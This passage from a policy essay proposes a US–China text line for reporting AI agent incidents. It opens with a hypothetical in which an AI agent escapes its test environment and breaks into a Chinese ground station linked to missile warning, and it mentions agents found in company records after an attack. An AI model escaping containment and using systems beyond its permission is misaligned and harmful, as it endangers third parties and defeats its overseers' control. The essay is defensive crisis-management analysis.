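Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills when the agent escapes its test environment. It breaks into a commercial satellite ground station in China to use its computers. The station also relays data from Chinese missile-warning satellites, but the company does not know this. The agent's programs overload the station, and China's warning centre loses part of its data.

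China has been developing early-warning systems that would let it launch on warning, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*. Chinese experts cited there think AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear infrastructure could increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons in a crisis. A Chinese agent in an American warning network would be dangerous too. Al-Sayed notes that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review suggests the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, possibly including cyberattacks.

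The table assumes that the company notices the escape within ten minutes, which is far quicker than OpenAI managed in 2026.

| Minutes | Without a staffed line | With a staffed line |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | The warning centre loses data, and Chinese technicians trace the intrusion to American addresses | The same |
| 10–20 | The company stops the copy it can see and looks for someone in government to tell | The company stops the copy it can see and calls the American duty desk, as the law requires |
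| 20–30 | Chinese commanders tell their leaders that the United States may be blinding the warning system before an attack | The American desk sends a first message, and the Chinese desk checks the signature and forwards it to the leaders and the warning centre |
| 30–45 | China raises the readiness of some missile units, and American intelligence notices but cannot explain it | Chinese technicians match the addresses in the message to the intrusion and disconnect the station, while commanders check that other sensors show no launch |
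| 45–60 | American officials try the embassy and request a call on the defence line, while their own commanders consider raising readiness | The two desks look for other copies of the agent, and China can explain any change in its forces' readiness |

The message gives Chinese commanders a plausible explanation to test and a reason to wait for the result. It does not prove that the United States is innocent, and they should still trust their other sensors more. In the middle of a war over Taiwan, they might not believe the message at all.

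If the company took weeks to notice the intrusion, the American desk would have nothing to send. China could still use the line to ask about it and list the addresses involved, and the American desk could then have every large AI company search its records. The companies would have to answer within minutes, but OpenAI took four days to find its agents in its own records after Hugging Face announced the attack.

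The first message might contain these fields, with the escape at 03:00 UTC:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 0417, sent 03:22 UTC |
| Type | First notice (other choices: question, update, closure, test) |
| Event | An American company's AI agent has entered networks in China without permission |
| Timing | Escape about 03:00, detected 03:10 |
| Systems affected | At least one satellite ground station, possibly others |
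| Government role | No known order, still under investigation |
| Present state | One copy stopped, others possible |
| Identifying details | Network addresses and account names the agent used |
| Suggested steps | Block these addresses and compare any affected data with other sources |
| Still unknown | Whether other copies exist and whether the agent changed any data |
| Next update | By 03:40 |
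| Reply requested | Confirmation of receipt by 03:27 |
| Authentication | Digital signature |

The wording of "government role" matters most, because in 22 minutes a duty officer can't rule out a secret operation by another agency. If the officer denied any government role and was wrong, China might never trust the line again. The message also leaves out how the agent escaped and which software flaw it used. Technicians could discuss the flaw later if China needed to repair it.

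### Objections

A notice could reveal secrets, such as what an American model can do or how investigators detected it, and a detailed reply could confirm that an ordinary-looking ground station serves the warning system. Kahl acknowledges that the openness needed to build confidence can create security weaknesses and fears of espionage. The form above limits this risk because it mainly requires facts that the victim could find in its own network, and the recipient only has to confirm receipt. A government could still reveal something by asking about one network more urgently than others.

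Deception is harder to guard against. A government could launch a deliberate cyberattack and send a notice calling it an accident so that the other side would hold back. Distrust over technology is already high. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, notes that the United States has restricted some Chinese technology imports on cybersecurity grounds, while a Chinese government database reported an alleged backdoor in an Anthropic product.

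The usefulness of an accident notice depends on how often governments lie. Suppose that before any message arrives, an accident and an attack seem equally likely. If a government sends a notice after 80% of real accidents and a false one with 20% of attacks, receiving a notice raises the probability of an accident from 50% to 80%. If it sent false notices with 80% of attacks, the probability would stay at 50% and the notice would provide no information. A record of accurate messages therefore makes the line more useful, although a government might lie only once, when the stakes are highest. For that reason, governments should never use a notice to ask the recipient to switch off its defences.

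Governments could also excuse deliberate attacks by blaming a runaway agent. They can already do that in a public statement with no details, but on the incident line they would have to give times, addresses and account names that the victim could check. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the dialogue with Sisson, wants crisis channels to include technical ways of telling real failures from hostile acts. Such checks would expose careless lies but might miss skilled ones, since a military hacker could use the same commercial model as the company. Governments could reduce the reward for lying by agreeing that whichever government reports an incident must help stop the agent and repair the damage, whatever the cause.

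The best-supported objection is that nobody will answer. Calls failed in 2001 and 2023, and Karson and Koh report that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline also went unanswered in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, compare announcements of new US–China military channels to a ritual that is unlikely to have any practical effect. China may also see proposals for AI deals as a covert way to contain its rise, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*.

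A text line would handle this better than a telephone, because a written warning can be useful even if the recipient never replies. Chinese commanders in the example could compare the addresses with their own data while their leaders were still deciding what to say. The Chinese desk would only have to read the message and pass it on. If China refused to staff the desk, there would be no remedy. Karson and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to see roughly equal danger in AI incidents, so that neither demands concessions for taking part. They find some signs of this shared view, including Xi's repeated calls for better risk warning and emergency response, but it may not last through a serious political dispute.

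### Russia, India and Pakistan

An escaped agent could reach any country's networks, as the Australian case shows. Karson and Koh would start with only the United States and China, leaving room for others later, because those two countries lead in advanced AI and two governments can agree more easily than several. Connecting every pair among the United States, China, Russia, India and Pakistan would take ten separate lines, so a common message format would save a lot of negotiation.

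Russia would be the easiest country to include, because Washington and Moscow could add a form for AI incidents to their 2013 cyber arrangements without building anything new. The 1971 accidents agreement could also cover interference by an AI agent in a Russian warning network, although Russia would have the duty to report it as the country that detected it. China has no equivalent agreement with the United States.

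India and Pakistan could add AI incidents to the weekly contacts between their armies. This would help if one country's military software caused the problem. But an agent loose in both countries might well come from an American or Chinese company, and neither army would know what it was designed to do. Washington and Beijing would have to send both countries the same warning at the same time, since warning only one could make the other suspicious. India and Pakistan are also neighbours, so a missile could arrive within minutes, before the agent's developer had told its own government.

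When there is so little time, technical limits inside the command systems may help more than a message. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* suggests that nuclear-armed states discuss automated "firebreaks", which would stop AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. For example, a firebreak in Pakistan's system could stop software from raising the readiness of nuclear forces solely because of a network fault. It would work even if the warning came late, but India could not easily verify that it existed.
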